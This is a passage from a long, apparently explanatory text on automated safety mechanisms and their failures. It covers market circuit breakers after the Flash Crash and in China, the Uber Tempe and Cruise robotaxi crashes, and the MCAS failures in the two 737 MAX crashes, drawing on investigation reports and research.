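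Aldrich and colleagues suggest that the labelling of late trades may have helped bring about the recovery. During the crash, reports of SPY trades reached the public data feed later and later, so traders saw increasingly stale prices. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the feed began to label these trades as late, as the rules required, and the recovery began immediately afterwards. They suggest that traders had withdrawn because they could not trust the data and came back once they could tell which prices were old. The labelling began shortly after the CME pause, so their effects are hard to separate. In their draft, they call the evidence "preliminary and tenuous" and say the pause may have been necessary for the recovery but not sufficient.

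Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The Flash Crash*, present suggestive evidence that arbitrage between markets had broken down, leaving the fund to rely on buyers in the E-mini market alone. That would help explain the size of the price drop more than its reversal.

The pause very probably broke the chain of stop-loss orders, because the next ones were due and could not trade. It may also have produced the 40-point rally, but that is much less certain. Trading in the shares suggests that prices would have recovered anyway, perhaps after a deeper fall and many more trades at absurd prices. Preventing that fall and those trades would be a real benefit, though a smaller one than CME claimed.

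### Pauses for every share

In June 2010 the SEC approved a trial of five-minute pauses for any share in the S&P 500 that moved 10 per cent within five minutes. When the share's main exchange paused it, all the others had to pause it too, so orders could not be rerouted to an exchange that was still trading it. A ban on stub quotes followed in November. From 2013, limit-up/limit-down replaced the trial. It prevents trades outside a band around each share's average price over the previous five minutes. For large companies, the band is 5 per cent either side during most of the day and wider near the opening. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes on every exchange.

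On Monday 24 August 2015, prices dropped sharply at the opening after falls in markets abroad. Fund managers at BlackRock, a large seller of ETFs, called the day the first real test of the reforms (Novick, De Jesus and colleagues, 2015). According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, trading paused 1,278 times, and 1,058 of those pauses were in just 327 ETFs and similar products. That is an average of more than three pauses per product, so for many of them one five-minute pause did not settle the price.

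In 2010, Donohue warned that if the shares in an index paused at different times, nobody would know what the index was worth, and firms that trade index products would place fewer orders. Something like this happened on 24 August 2015, when nearly half of the shares underlying ETFs did not begin trading at the New York opening because of other safeguards there. Some funds traded far below the value of what they held, according to the SEC's chair, Mary Jo White, in Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs*.

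Missing prices cannot be the whole explanation. InvestmentNews reported that a fund tracking the Nasdaq-100 index also swung wildly, although every Nasdaq share opened on time. SEC economists found that 302 of the 1,569 ETFs trading that morning paused, and that the measures people normally use (a fund's size, typical trading volume and typical volatility) did not predict which ones. Sudden jumps in volume and drops in available orders were more informative, at least in a group of 20 very similar funds.

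### China's market-wide breaker

China introduced a breaker for its entire stock market on 1 January 2016. A 5 per cent move in the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, would halt trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent move would close the market for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day, the index fell 5 per cent, then reached 7 per cent about seven minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January it passed both levels within about half an hour of the opening. The regulator suspended the breaker that night, after four trading days, and its spokesman said the harm had outweighed the benefit.

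A halted market is not quite a safe state, because people who own shares cannot sell them. Investors who expect a halt have a reason to sell before it comes, and their selling brings it closer. Economists call this the magnet effect. China's design made it hard to avoid, since after the first halt the market had to fall only 2 more percentage points to close altogether. The first two triggers of the US market-wide breaker are now falls of 7 and 13 per cent. The breaker halted trading on four days in March 2020, and the market did not go on to fall 13 per cent on any of them.

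Chinese shares also fell because the economy was slowing, the currency was weakening, and investors feared that large shareholders would soon be free to sell. Shares fell again, by about 5 per cent, on 11 January, after the breaker had been removed.

### What research says about pauses

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing, 2024) uses a mathematical model to show how the magnet effect can arise without panic. In the model, optimistic investors borrow to buy more shares, which is safe only while they can sell quickly. Because a market-wide closure would stop them from selling, they reduce their holdings as the trigger approaches, and more pessimistic investors increasingly set the price. Prices become more volatile near the trigger and more likely to hit it. This result depends on how much investors disagree and borrow.

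Hautsch and Horvath's *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* (2019) used Nasdaq order data to study the pauses in single shares that the US introduced after the Flash Crash. It found that a pause tended to break a price trend and helped the market find a new price, which supports having one. But volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices rose after trading resumed, whereas regulators had hoped that pauses would calm the market. Traders also behaved differently when they expected a pause. These pauses lasted five minutes, long enough for people to anticipate and worry about. CME's pause lasted five seconds in a single contract, and came after a half-second drop that left traders almost no time to sell ahead of it.

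## Uber's test car in Tempe (2018) and Cruise's robotaxi in San Francisco (2023)

CME's Stop Logic could act on the price alone, but a self-driving car has to work out what is in front of it before it can tell whether to stop. On 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Its sensors had first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. In San Francisco in October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), stopped after hitting a pedestrian but then pulled over with her underneath it.

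The main record of the Tempe crash is the National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The board's *Vehicle Automation Report* gives more detail on the software.

### The last six seconds in Tempe

The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added its own driving computer, cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light). The computer did all the driving on routes Uber had mapped in advance. An Uber employee, the operator, sat in the driver's seat to watch the road. She could take over at any moment by steering, braking or pushing down a red knob.

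At 9:58 p.m., Uber's test car was travelling at about 44 mph in a 45 mph zone. A 49-year-old woman was walking across the road from the car's left, at a place with no crosswalk.

| Seconds before impact | Classification of the woman | Predicted path, or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane |
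| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between standing still and driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the computer plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, with no room left to steer around; the computer suppresses braking for one second |
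| 0.2 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; an alert sounds and the computer plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | The operator turns the wheel, which disengages the computer |
| 0 | | Impact at about 39 mph |

The software predicted an object's path from its previous positions and a "goal" that depended on its type. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. Unknown objects had no goal, so it treated them as stationary. Whenever it reclassified an object, it discarded the object's previous positions, so it repeatedly lost the record of the woman's movement as she crossed the road.

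The sensors detected the woman early enough, but the software took another 4.4 seconds to treat her as a hazard. It never classified her as a pedestrian. If it had done so consistently, it might have predicted her path from her speed. It also did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians outside a crosswalk. Uber knew that people crossed outside crosswalks, because it trained operators to expect it, and its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

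### Why the car did not brake hard

Uber limited the computer's braking to 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g), and the braking could increase by at most 5 metres per second squared each second. The software classed any situation that needed harder or more sudden braking as an emergency, and then suppressed braking for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could take over during that second.

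If the hazard remained and braking within the limits could still prevent a collision, the car braked as hard as the limits allowed. If that braking could not prevent a collision, the car sounded an alert and slowed gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

Uber told the NTSB that it suppressed braking because it was worried about false alarms, in which the car would brake or swerve violently for a hazard that did not exist. Nuisance stops of this kind can hurt people. Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not say whether unexpected braking contributed to any of these, but braking hard for no reason makes such collisions more likely.

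The NTSB accepted that a short pause could be technically reasonable, but objected to combining it with a rule against braking hard when a collision was unavoidable. The pause made that rule more likely to apply. An emergency, by definition, already needed more braking than the limits allowed, and at 43 mph a second without braking brought the car about 19 metres closer, which increased the braking needed. After the pause, the car could brake fully only if the danger had eased by itself, for instance because the pedestrian had stepped back. Otherwise, the rules led to the gradual slowdown.

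Uber relied on the operator as the main safeguard in an emergency, but the car gave her no signal when it began suppressing braking. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for her to brake.

### What Volvo's own system would have done

Volvo had built the car with a system that warns the driver of an impending collision with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist, and brakes if the driver does not respond. The system was active whenever a person drove the car and switched off automatically whenever Uber's computer took over. Uber and Volvo said this was because their radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and because the brake unit could not choose between conflicting commands from two systems.

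After the crash, Volvo simulated its system's response with 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and angle. The system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before. Even with no response from the driver, the car avoided her in 17 of the 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

These results may be somewhat optimistic. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and that she walked in a straight line at a constant speed, and Volvo had an interest in the outcome. According to its published limits, the system could reduce the car's speed by up to 28 mph for a pedestrian and 30 mph for a cyclist, so a car travelling at 43 mph would still be moving at 13 to 15 mph. But a physical test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation, supports the general conclusion. The same model of car, travelling at the same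 speed, either avoided a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

Volvo's system would have started braking only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency. That was enough to prevent the collision in most of the simulations because the car did not have to stop completely. Slowing down gave the woman time to walk out of its path.

Uber later moved its radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system's braking command would take priority. Both systems were running together by December 2018, nine months after the crash. The incompatibility was real, but Uber could have solved it before testing at 45 mph on public roads.

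### The braking calculation

The distance a car needs to stop is its speed squared, divided by twice its deceleration. At the first detection the car was travelling at 44.3 mph, or 19.8 metres a second. With Uber's maximum braking of 7 metres per second squared, the stopping distance would have been

19.8² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 28 m

The NTSB puts the car about 107 metres from the woman at that moment, so it could have continued for about four seconds without braking and still stopped in time.

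The table repeats the calculation for later moments and adds a column for 0.92 g, the average deceleration that Tempe police found the car could achieve on that road. The last two distances to the woman are estimates from the recorded speeds.

| Seconds before impact | Speed | Distance to the woman | Stopping distance at 0.71 g | Stopping distance at 0.92 g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 (first detection) | 44.3 mph | 107 m | 28 m | 22 m |
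| 3.9 (car leaves a bend) | 44.8 mph | 74 m | 29 m | 22 m |
| 1.2 (emergency recognised) | 43.2 mph | 22 m | 27 m | 21 m |
| 0.2 (alert sounds) | 40.5 mph | 4 m | 23 m | 18 m |

With 1.2 seconds left before impact, the car could no longer stop in time without exceeding Uber's braking limit. Braking at 0.92 g would have stopped it with less than two metres to spare, but only if the brakes had reached full force instantly. A delay of a tenth of a second would have used up that margin.

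The table makes Uber's design look better than it was because it ignores the limit on how fast braking could build up. Under that limit the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach 0.71 g, so it had to start braking about 2.2 seconds before impact to stop in time. At that point the software still classified the woman as a bicycle riding along the next lane.

The calculation also suggests that accounts of the crash give the one-second suppression too much weight. If the car had started braking at 1.2 seconds, under the build-up limit, it would have hit her at 30 to 35 mph instead of 39. Without that limit, braking at 0.71 g would have cut the impact speed to about 17 mph. The car lost most of the time earlier, during the 4.4 seconds when its classifications kept changing.

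### The operator

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone, which was at the bottom of the centre console. Footage from inside the car shows that she looked down there for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. She looked down again about six seconds before impact and looked up with about one second left. Even full braking at that instant would not have stopped the car before it reached the pedestrian. The operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

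The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Video from the car's front camera shows the woman only in the last two seconds, but investigators who visited the site at night found the street much better lit than it looks in the video. In a reconstruction, a police officer driving at 5 mph saw, from 194 metres away, a colleague standing in for the woman. This is weak evidence of what a driver at 44 mph would see, since the officer knew where to look.

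The NTSB allowed that even an attentive driver might not have seen the woman until the car left the bend, 3.9 seconds before impact. It calculated that such a driver could still have stopped if they began braking fully within 1.9 seconds. That limit looks cautious, because it is close to 3.9 seconds minus the 2.1 seconds the car takes to stop, and a braking car takes longer to cover the same distance than one at constant speed. Based on the distances in the table, the driver would have had about 2.6 seconds.

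The NTSB called the operator's distraction a typical effect of *automation complacency*, meaning that people monitor an automated system less well than they should. She had completed the route 73 times with the computer driving. The research the NTSB cites supports Bainbridge's view of human vigilance, and also found that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely fail.

She put the phone in place before the trip began, knowing that Uber prohibited it, and later told investigators that it had been in her purse. This was arguably more than a loss of concentration. Complacency may still help explain why she took the risk, since few people would start a television show if they expected to have to grab the wheel. Other operators had also broken the phone rule. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18, dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. It checked the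 videos infrequently, usually after someone had reported a possible violation, so there may well have been more.

Investigators found no evidence that anyone at Uber had reviewed video of this operator before the crash. As with the 97 emails at Knight Capital, the information existed, but nobody had the job of acting on it in time.

Uber had also removed the employee most likely to notice that the operator was looking at her phone. Until autumn 2017, each test car carried two employees, one to watch the road and one to note unusual events on a laptop. Uber then simplified the note-taking with a tablet and gave both jobs to the operator, which allowed it to run more cars. The NTSB found that the change increased the demands on the operator, who now had to look away from the road to make notes, and removed a second person who could have spotted the hazard or reminded her of her duties.

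### Who was held responsible

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system. Contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency, all of which the NTSB attributed to an inadequate safety culture. At the time, Uber's self-driving division had no safety department or dedicated safety manager. The other contributing factors were the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did, possibly because methamphetamine had impaired her judgement, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

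The NTSB does not determine legal liability. Arizona prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and charged the operator in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

The order of the causes is open to question. The same report states that humans are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and Uber's design depended on a human doing that alone and without an alert. The operator broke a clear rule and could probably have prevented the death, but Uber should have expected that one of its 254 operators in Tempe would eventually look away at the wrong moment. It had also removed or limited everything else that could have stopped the car.

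Arizona law did little to prevent this. Until shortly before the crash, the state's only specific requirement for operating self-driving cars was that someone, inside or outside the car, direct its movement if necessary. An order of 1 March 2018 added conditions for cars with nobody inside, but cars with an operator only had to follow existing laws and regulations. Uber could satisfy these rules by having a person in the driver's seat, whether or not that person was likely to react in time.

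### What Uber changed

Uber stopped all testing on public roads the day after the crash and closed its Tempe operation in May. It resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. By then it had removed the suppression period and allowed the car to brake hard even when that would only make a collision less severe. The braking could also build up four times as fast. The software now kept an object's previous positions when its classification changed, and it could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk.

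Each car again carried two employees. A new camera system sounded a chime if the employee in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also hired experienced safety managers and made the safety department independent of the engineers developing the software.

Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software and reported that this version would have identified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before. Uber ran this test itself, on a crash its engineers had studied closely, so it is weak evidence of how the software would handle other hazards. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after eliminating the suppression, but that result covered only speeds up to 25 mph. At 25 mph, a car braking at 0.71 g stops in about 9 metres, a third of the distance it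 needs at 44 mph, so the software has more time to check a hazard before it must brake.

### Cruise's robotaxi

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman at a San Francisco intersection and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard but still hit her. It stopped, then started moving again to pull over, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries.

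Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel, mainly to establish what the company had told regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. Cruise filed the law firm's report with the California Public Utilities Commission (Cruise, 2024), and the detailed timeline here comes from the blogger Dan Luu's notes on that report. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2024), writing after a first, same-day reading, points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients include both Cruise and GM, and that the report documents Cruise's internal discussions at length but not GM's.

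Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that after a collision, the car's software automatically chose between pulling over out of traffic and remaining stationary, depending on factors such as the location and apparent severity of the impact. Pulling over makes sense after a minor scrape, since a car stopped in a traffic lane blocks the road and another vehicle may hit it. In this case the software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision and chose to pull over. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent found that the software had failed to locate the woman, misjudged which part of the car had hit her and got the car's own position wrong.

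The brakes worked, and when the car first stopped it was in a safe state, at least for the woman. The harm that followed came from a program meant to make the car safer after a crash. The design was based on the assumption that the roadside was safer than the place where the car had stopped, which is false when a person is underneath. It also depended on the software recognising this exception immediately after a collision in which it had lost track of the person it hit.

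Cruise had programmed the car to travel up to 100 feet (30 metres) when pulling over. It stopped after 20 feet (6 metres) because one wheel was spinning against the woman's leg, and the software interpreted the difference in wheel speeds as a failed sensor. The software had not detected that the car was dragging someone.

### What the remote staff could do

Cruise's remote assistance staff could connect to its cars. Immediately after the collision, the car sent them a three-second, low-resolution video clip. One remote worker later told Cruise that they had seen and heard the impact, and another reported that the car "was already pulling over to the side". Quinn Emanuel learned of these accounts only after Cruise had laid off many of its staff, and could not interview either worker.

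It is unclear whether remote assistance connected before the car moved off. Cruise's chief operating officer wrote the next morning that it had moved one or two car lengths before remote assistance connected. However, an engineer working from the remote centre's data described the car as standing still in the first remote session and then driving forward. The chief operating officer also mentioned an emergency stop, without making clear who or what triggered it.

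Even with a connection, the staff had only about 3.5 seconds to act, assuming the car accelerated evenly to 7.7 mph and then slowed evenly over the 20 feet. In that time, a remote worker would have had to recognize from a poor image that a person was under the car, decide to intervene and send a command. The staff could have helped if the car had stayed where it was and waited for instructions, but Cruise's software started the pullover without waiting for their approval.

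### After the collision

More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next morning. In briefings that day, Cruise played or tried to play regulators a video of the whole event but did not mention the dragging. Internet problems may have kept some regulators from seeing it on the video. Cruise emphasised the law firm's finding that the evidence did not establish an intent to deceive. California suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars on 24 October, and two days later Cruise paused its driverless operations nationwide. The chief executive resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off 24 per cent of its employees, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

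In November, Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems. It said the update would have kept the car stationary on 2 October. It also estimated that, without the update, a collision of this kind with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise's cars had driven just over 5 million miles without a driver when this collision happened, too few to test the estimate.

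The recall corrected how the software chose between pulling over and staying put. A more cautious rule would keep the car stopped after any collision that might involve a person, until someone had checked around and under it. That would block traffic more often and create some risk of a second crash, but it would not depend on the software correctly identifying what it had hit.

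## The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes (2018 and 2019)

An airliner cannot stop safely until it lands, whereas Cruise's robotaxi could have stayed where it first stopped. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX 8, crashed into the Java Sea 11 minutes after leaving Jakarta. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, also a 737 MAX 8, crashed less than six minutes after starting its take-off from Addis Ababa. All 346 people on the two aircraft died.

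In both crashes, a flight-control function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor gave a false reading. The pilots had two switches that could stop it, but the Lion Air crew never used them. The Ethiopian crew did, but then could not bring the aircraft back into balance by hand.

The main records are the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport accident investigator, and the *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) by EAIB, its Ethiopian counterpart. The NTSB took part in both investigations because the aircraft were American-made. Its *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (September 2019) examines what Boeing assumed about pilots during the certification of MCAS.

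### What MCAS did

The horizontal stabilizer is the small wing at an aircraft's tail. Pilots raise or lower the nose with the control column, which moves the elevators, hinged panels at the stabilizer's rear edge. On a 737, an electric motor can also tilt the whole stabilizer. Pilots trim the aircraft by using thumb switches on the control wheel to tilt the stabilizer until the aircraft holds its attitude without any pull or push on the column. If the stabilizer tilts too far nose-down, even a hard pull on the column cannot keep the nose up. The stabilizer's position ranges from 0 units (nose-down) to 17 (nose-up), with 4 as neutral.

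The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s. Boeing found that these engines tended to push the nose up when the aircraft flew at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle is too high, the wing stalls, or loses lift. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to tilt the stabilizer and push the nose down when the angle was high. MCAS at first worked only at higher speeds, but Boeing later extended it to low speeds.

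MCAS operated only when a pilot was flying by hand, the flaps (wing panels extended for take-off and landing) were fully retracted, and the measured angle of attack was above a threshold. The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one at a time and did not compare their readings. Each activation could move the stabilizer for about ten seconds. A pilot could interrupt it with the thumb switches, but if the measured angle was still above the threshold five seconds after the pilot released them, MCAS activated again.

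With a working sensor, lowering the nose reduces the angle of attack, and MCAS returns the stabilizer to its earlier position. A faulty sensor can read high whatever the aircraft does. Each time the pilots trimmed the nose back up, they allowed MCAS to activate again five seconds later.

### The cutout switches

Two switches on the console between the pilots disconnect the stabilizer's motor. In the procedure for a runaway stabilizer, meaning one that moves without a command, the pilots hold the column firmly, disengage the autopilot and automatic throttle, set both switches to "cutout", and then trim by hand. The 737 has mechanical wheels on either side of the console for hand trimming (AVweb, *Report At Odds With Claim That Ethiopian Pilots Followed Boeing Guidance*).

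The pilots had to recognise an MCAS fault as runaway trim. Boeing expected them to do so if the stabilizer moved nose-down continuously, but MCAS moved it in bursts that stopped on their own or as soon as a pilot pressed a thumb switch. The 737 also has a speed trim system that moves the stabilizer automatically in normal flight, so movement alone was not an obvious sign of a fault.

On earlier 737s, one of the two cutout switches stopped only the automatic commands, so a pilot could use it and still adjust the stabilizer electrically with the thumb switches. The encyclopedia article *Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302* notes that on the MAX both cutout switches disabled all electric control of the stabilizer. Pilots who used them to stop MCAS therefore also lost the thumb switches, the easiest way to correct what MCAS had done.

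Pilots did not learn that MCAS existed until after the first crash. KNKT found no information about it in the flight manual or in pilot training.

### The flight before Lion Air 610

On 28 October 2018, the day before the first crash, technicians in Denpasar, Bali, replaced the aircraft's left angle-of-attack sensor after problems with the captain's speed and altitude displays. According to The Independent, the replacement was a second-hand part from a supplier in Florida. It read 21 degrees too high, and the installation test did not reveal the error.

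A Lion Air crew flew the aircraft to Jakarta that evening. As the nose lifted at take-off, the captain's control column began to shake, warning of an approaching stall, and it kept shaking for the whole flight. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down several times, and they trimmed it back up each time. They then noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself.

The captain set the switches to cutout, and the nose-down movements stopped. He later set them back to normal, but the problem returned almost immediately, so he cut the power again. The crew trimmed by hand and landed in Jakarta. The Independent reported that a third pilot, travelling in the cockpit as a passenger, had helped them.

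After landing, the crew reported disagreements between the speed and altitude displays and a warning light related to the forces on the column. They did not report that the column had shaken or that they had used the cutout switches, so the next crew had no record that the aircraft had needed those switches the night before.

### Lion Air 610

The captain of flight 610 had the flu, and the first officer had received a call at 4 a.m. to take a flight that was not on his schedule. The cockpit recorder captured no discussion of the problems in the maintenance log. At take-off, the left control column started shaking, and the two pilots' displays showed different speeds and altitudes.

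MCAS first activated about two minutes after take-off, when the flaps were fully retracted, and ran for ten seconds. The aircraft lost about 600 feet. The captain called for the flaps to be extended again, which disabled MCAS, although nothing in the pilots' training would have told them this. About two and a half minutes later the flaps were retracted again, with no recorded discussion, and MCAS resumed.

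KNKT's timeline lists 26 more activations from then until the end of the flight. The captain faced the first 21 in just over five minutes, about one every 15 seconds, and trimmed the nose back up after each, while the first officer answered air traffic control and searched the handbook for the unreliable airspeed checklist. The captain had asked for its memorised steps early in the flight, and the first officer took three minutes and 40 seconds to find the page. The checklist covered the false speed readings, not the stabilizer.

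The captain then asked the first officer to take over. The published transcript contains no warning from him about the trim he had been correcting. Over the next minute, MCAS moved the stabilizer nose-down for a total of about 24 seconds, while the first officer trimmed nose-up for about ten. The stabilizer went from 5.4 units to 0.3. The first officer was pulling with 93 pounds of force (42 kg) as the aircraft dived.

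About eight and a half minutes passed between the first activation and the start of that last minute. At any point, the crew could have stopped the system in a second or two by setting two switches and then flown as the previous crew had, but they did not identify the fault in time.

### Ethiopian 302

On 7 November 2018, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an emergency directive to 737 MAX operators. It described the repeated nose-down trim that a false angle-of-attack reading could cause, and required pilots to use the runaway stabilizer procedure and leave the switches in cutout for the rest of the flight. Ethiopian Airlines' records show that the airline added these instructions to its flight manual. Unlike the Lion Air crews, the crew of flight 302 had therefore received a description of the fault and its remedy.

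Shortly after take-off, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees while the right read about 15. The captain's column began to shake. He tried three times to engage the autopilot. It engaged on the third attempt but disconnected after about half a minute, and MCAS activated four seconds later. The table shows the rest of the EAIB's timeline.

| Time after first MCAS activation | Event | Stabilizer position |
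|---|---|---|
| 0 s | MCAS moves the stabilizer nose-down for 9 s | 4.6 to 2.1 units |
| 14 s | Captain trims nose-up for about 2 s | 2.3 |
| 22 s | Second activation, lasting about 7 s | |
| 28 s | Captain trims nose-up for 9 s, which interrupts MCAS | 2.3 |
| 38 s | First officer has suggested the cutout switches, and the crew use them | 2.3 |
| 43 s | MCAS commands a third movement, but the stabilizer does not move | 2.3 |
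| 1 min 21 s | Overspeed warning starts | |
| 1 min 47 s to 1 min 56 s | First officer tries to trim by hand and says it is not working | |
| 3 min 4 s | Captain says the pull on the column is not enough, then "Put them up"; the recorder picks up a click | |
| 3 min 11 s | Two short nose-up inputs from the thumb switches | 2.3 |
| 3 min 21 s | Fourth activation, lasting about 5 s | 2.3 to 1.0 |
| 3 min 44 s | Recording ends | |

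The first officer, who had only 361 flying hours, correctly suggested cutting power to the stabilizer within 38 seconds of the first MCAS activation. This stopped MCAS from moving the stabilizer, but when the crew cut the power, the stabilizer was still 2.3 units below its position before MCAS activated. For the next two and a half minutes, they had to pull on the column with an average force of 94 pounds (43 kg) to stay level.

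The engines remained near take-off power, and the aircraft accelerated from 332 knots to more than 360, above its limit of 340. As speed increases, the air pushes harder on the stabilizer and makes the hand wheels more difficult to turn. The first officer tried to turn them for about nine seconds, and the stabilizer was at the same position when its electric power returned.

The evidence that the crew restored power to the electric trim is strong. The recorded click sounded like the cutout switches moving, and the flight recorder registered commands from the thumb switches, which it does only when both cutout switches are in the normal position. The crew's reason is less certain. The Independent concluded from the preliminary report that they wanted to correct the trim electrically because they could not do it by hand. The captain's remark that pulling was not enough fits this, but the crew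 gave no explicit reason on the recording.

With power restored, the crew had a way to correct the trim but used it only briefly. On the Lion Air flight, the captain's thumb switches once moved the stabilizer 1.6 units in about 8 seconds, or 0.2 units a second. At that rate, going from 2.3 back to 4.6 units would have taken

(4.6 − 2.3) ÷ 0.2 ≈ 12 s

MCAS would not have activated while the captain held the switch, and he could then have cut the power again with the aircraft in balance. The motor may have moved more slowly at Ethiopian 302's higher speed, so 12 seconds is probably a minimum. The FAA's directive included a note that pilots could use electric trim to relieve the forces before setting the switches to cutout. The order mattered because cutout left the stabilizer wherever it was.

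### The assumption about pilot response

Before an airliner is certified, its manufacturer must classify how dangerous each possible failure would be. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", a category below "hazardous" and "catastrophic" that covers failures that reduce control or increase the pilots' workload. The rating determines how reliable the equipment must be, and FAA rules do not allow a single failure to have a catastrophic result. A more severe rating would have made it much harder to justify relying on one sensor.

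Boeing's "major" rating depended on pilots responding promptly and correctly. Boeing assumed that they would easily recognise the movement and counter it with the normal controls, without exceptional skill or strength, then immediately trim away the force on the column. If the problem continued, they would follow their memorised procedure. Boeing told the NTSB that it applied these assumptions to all its models and took them from FAA guidance. In its flight-test guide, the FAA did tell manufacturers to assume that a pilot would act immediately to relieve such forces.

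In practice, "immediately" meant about four seconds, which an internal Boeing document described as the typical reaction time. The document emerged during a US House transportation committee investigation. According to it, a reaction time of more than ten seconds had proved catastrophic because the pilot could not stop the aircraft from going too fast. The committee's majority staff reported in September 2020 that this result came from a 2012 simulator session, and that Boeing employees who represented the FAA within the company knew of it but did not report it to the agency.

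Boeing's simulator tests also left out most of what the crews would face. Boeing made the stabilizer move as MCAS would have moved it, so the pilots felt the force on the column, saw the trim wheel turn and noticed the nose drop. It did not simulate the false sensor reading that would cause the movement, which would also have set off the stall warning and the alerts for disagreeing speed and altitude. A test pilot who expects something to go wrong and has one symptom can diagnose the problem much more easily than a crew with five or six.

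The next table compares the assumption with the three flights.

| | First nose-up trim after MCAS started | Cutout switches used |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's assumption | About 4 s | If the movement continued |
| Lion Air, 28 October | Not given in KNKT's summary | After several activations |
| Lion Air 610 | 11 s | Never |
| Ethiopian 302 | 14 s | After 38 s |

Trimming is only part of the response, and the Ethiopian captain was already pulling on the column when he began to trim. Even so, both accident crews took more than ten seconds to trim the first time. They survived that activation, so the simulator result did not exactly match what happened.

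Reaction time does not fully explain the Lion Air crash, however. Judging from KNKT's timeline, the captain took four to five seconds on average to begin countering MCAS in the 21 activations he faced after the flaps were retracted for the second time. This is close to what Boeing had assumed, but Boeing had also expected pilots to then diagnose a runaway stabilizer, which the captain never did.

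The NTSB attributed the mismatch largely to the number of alerts. It cited research showing that competing alerts can overload people mentally, narrow their attention, and lead to late or badly prioritised responses. It compared the two crashes with Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after a series of failure messages did not help the crew find the underlying problem. The MAX alerts were also misleading, because most pointed to airspeed, and the Lion Air crew went to the airspeed checklist.

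The crew on 28 October had the same alerts and landed safely, but they too needed several MCAS activations to work out how to respond, and they had a third pilot who did not have to fly the aircraft or talk to controllers. Their flight is evidence that the fault was survivable, but only weak evidence that a normal crew of two could be relied on to survive it.

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It asked the FAA to reassess designs that depend on immediate pilot action, taking all the resulting alerts into account, and to develop better methods for testing assumptions about how pilots respond, among other things. The NTSB's chairman told the Senate that Indonesia's final report had repeated all seven recommendations and added 25 more for seven organisations (Sumwalt, 2019, *Aviation Safety and the Future of Boeing's 737 MAX*).

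### The dispute over blame

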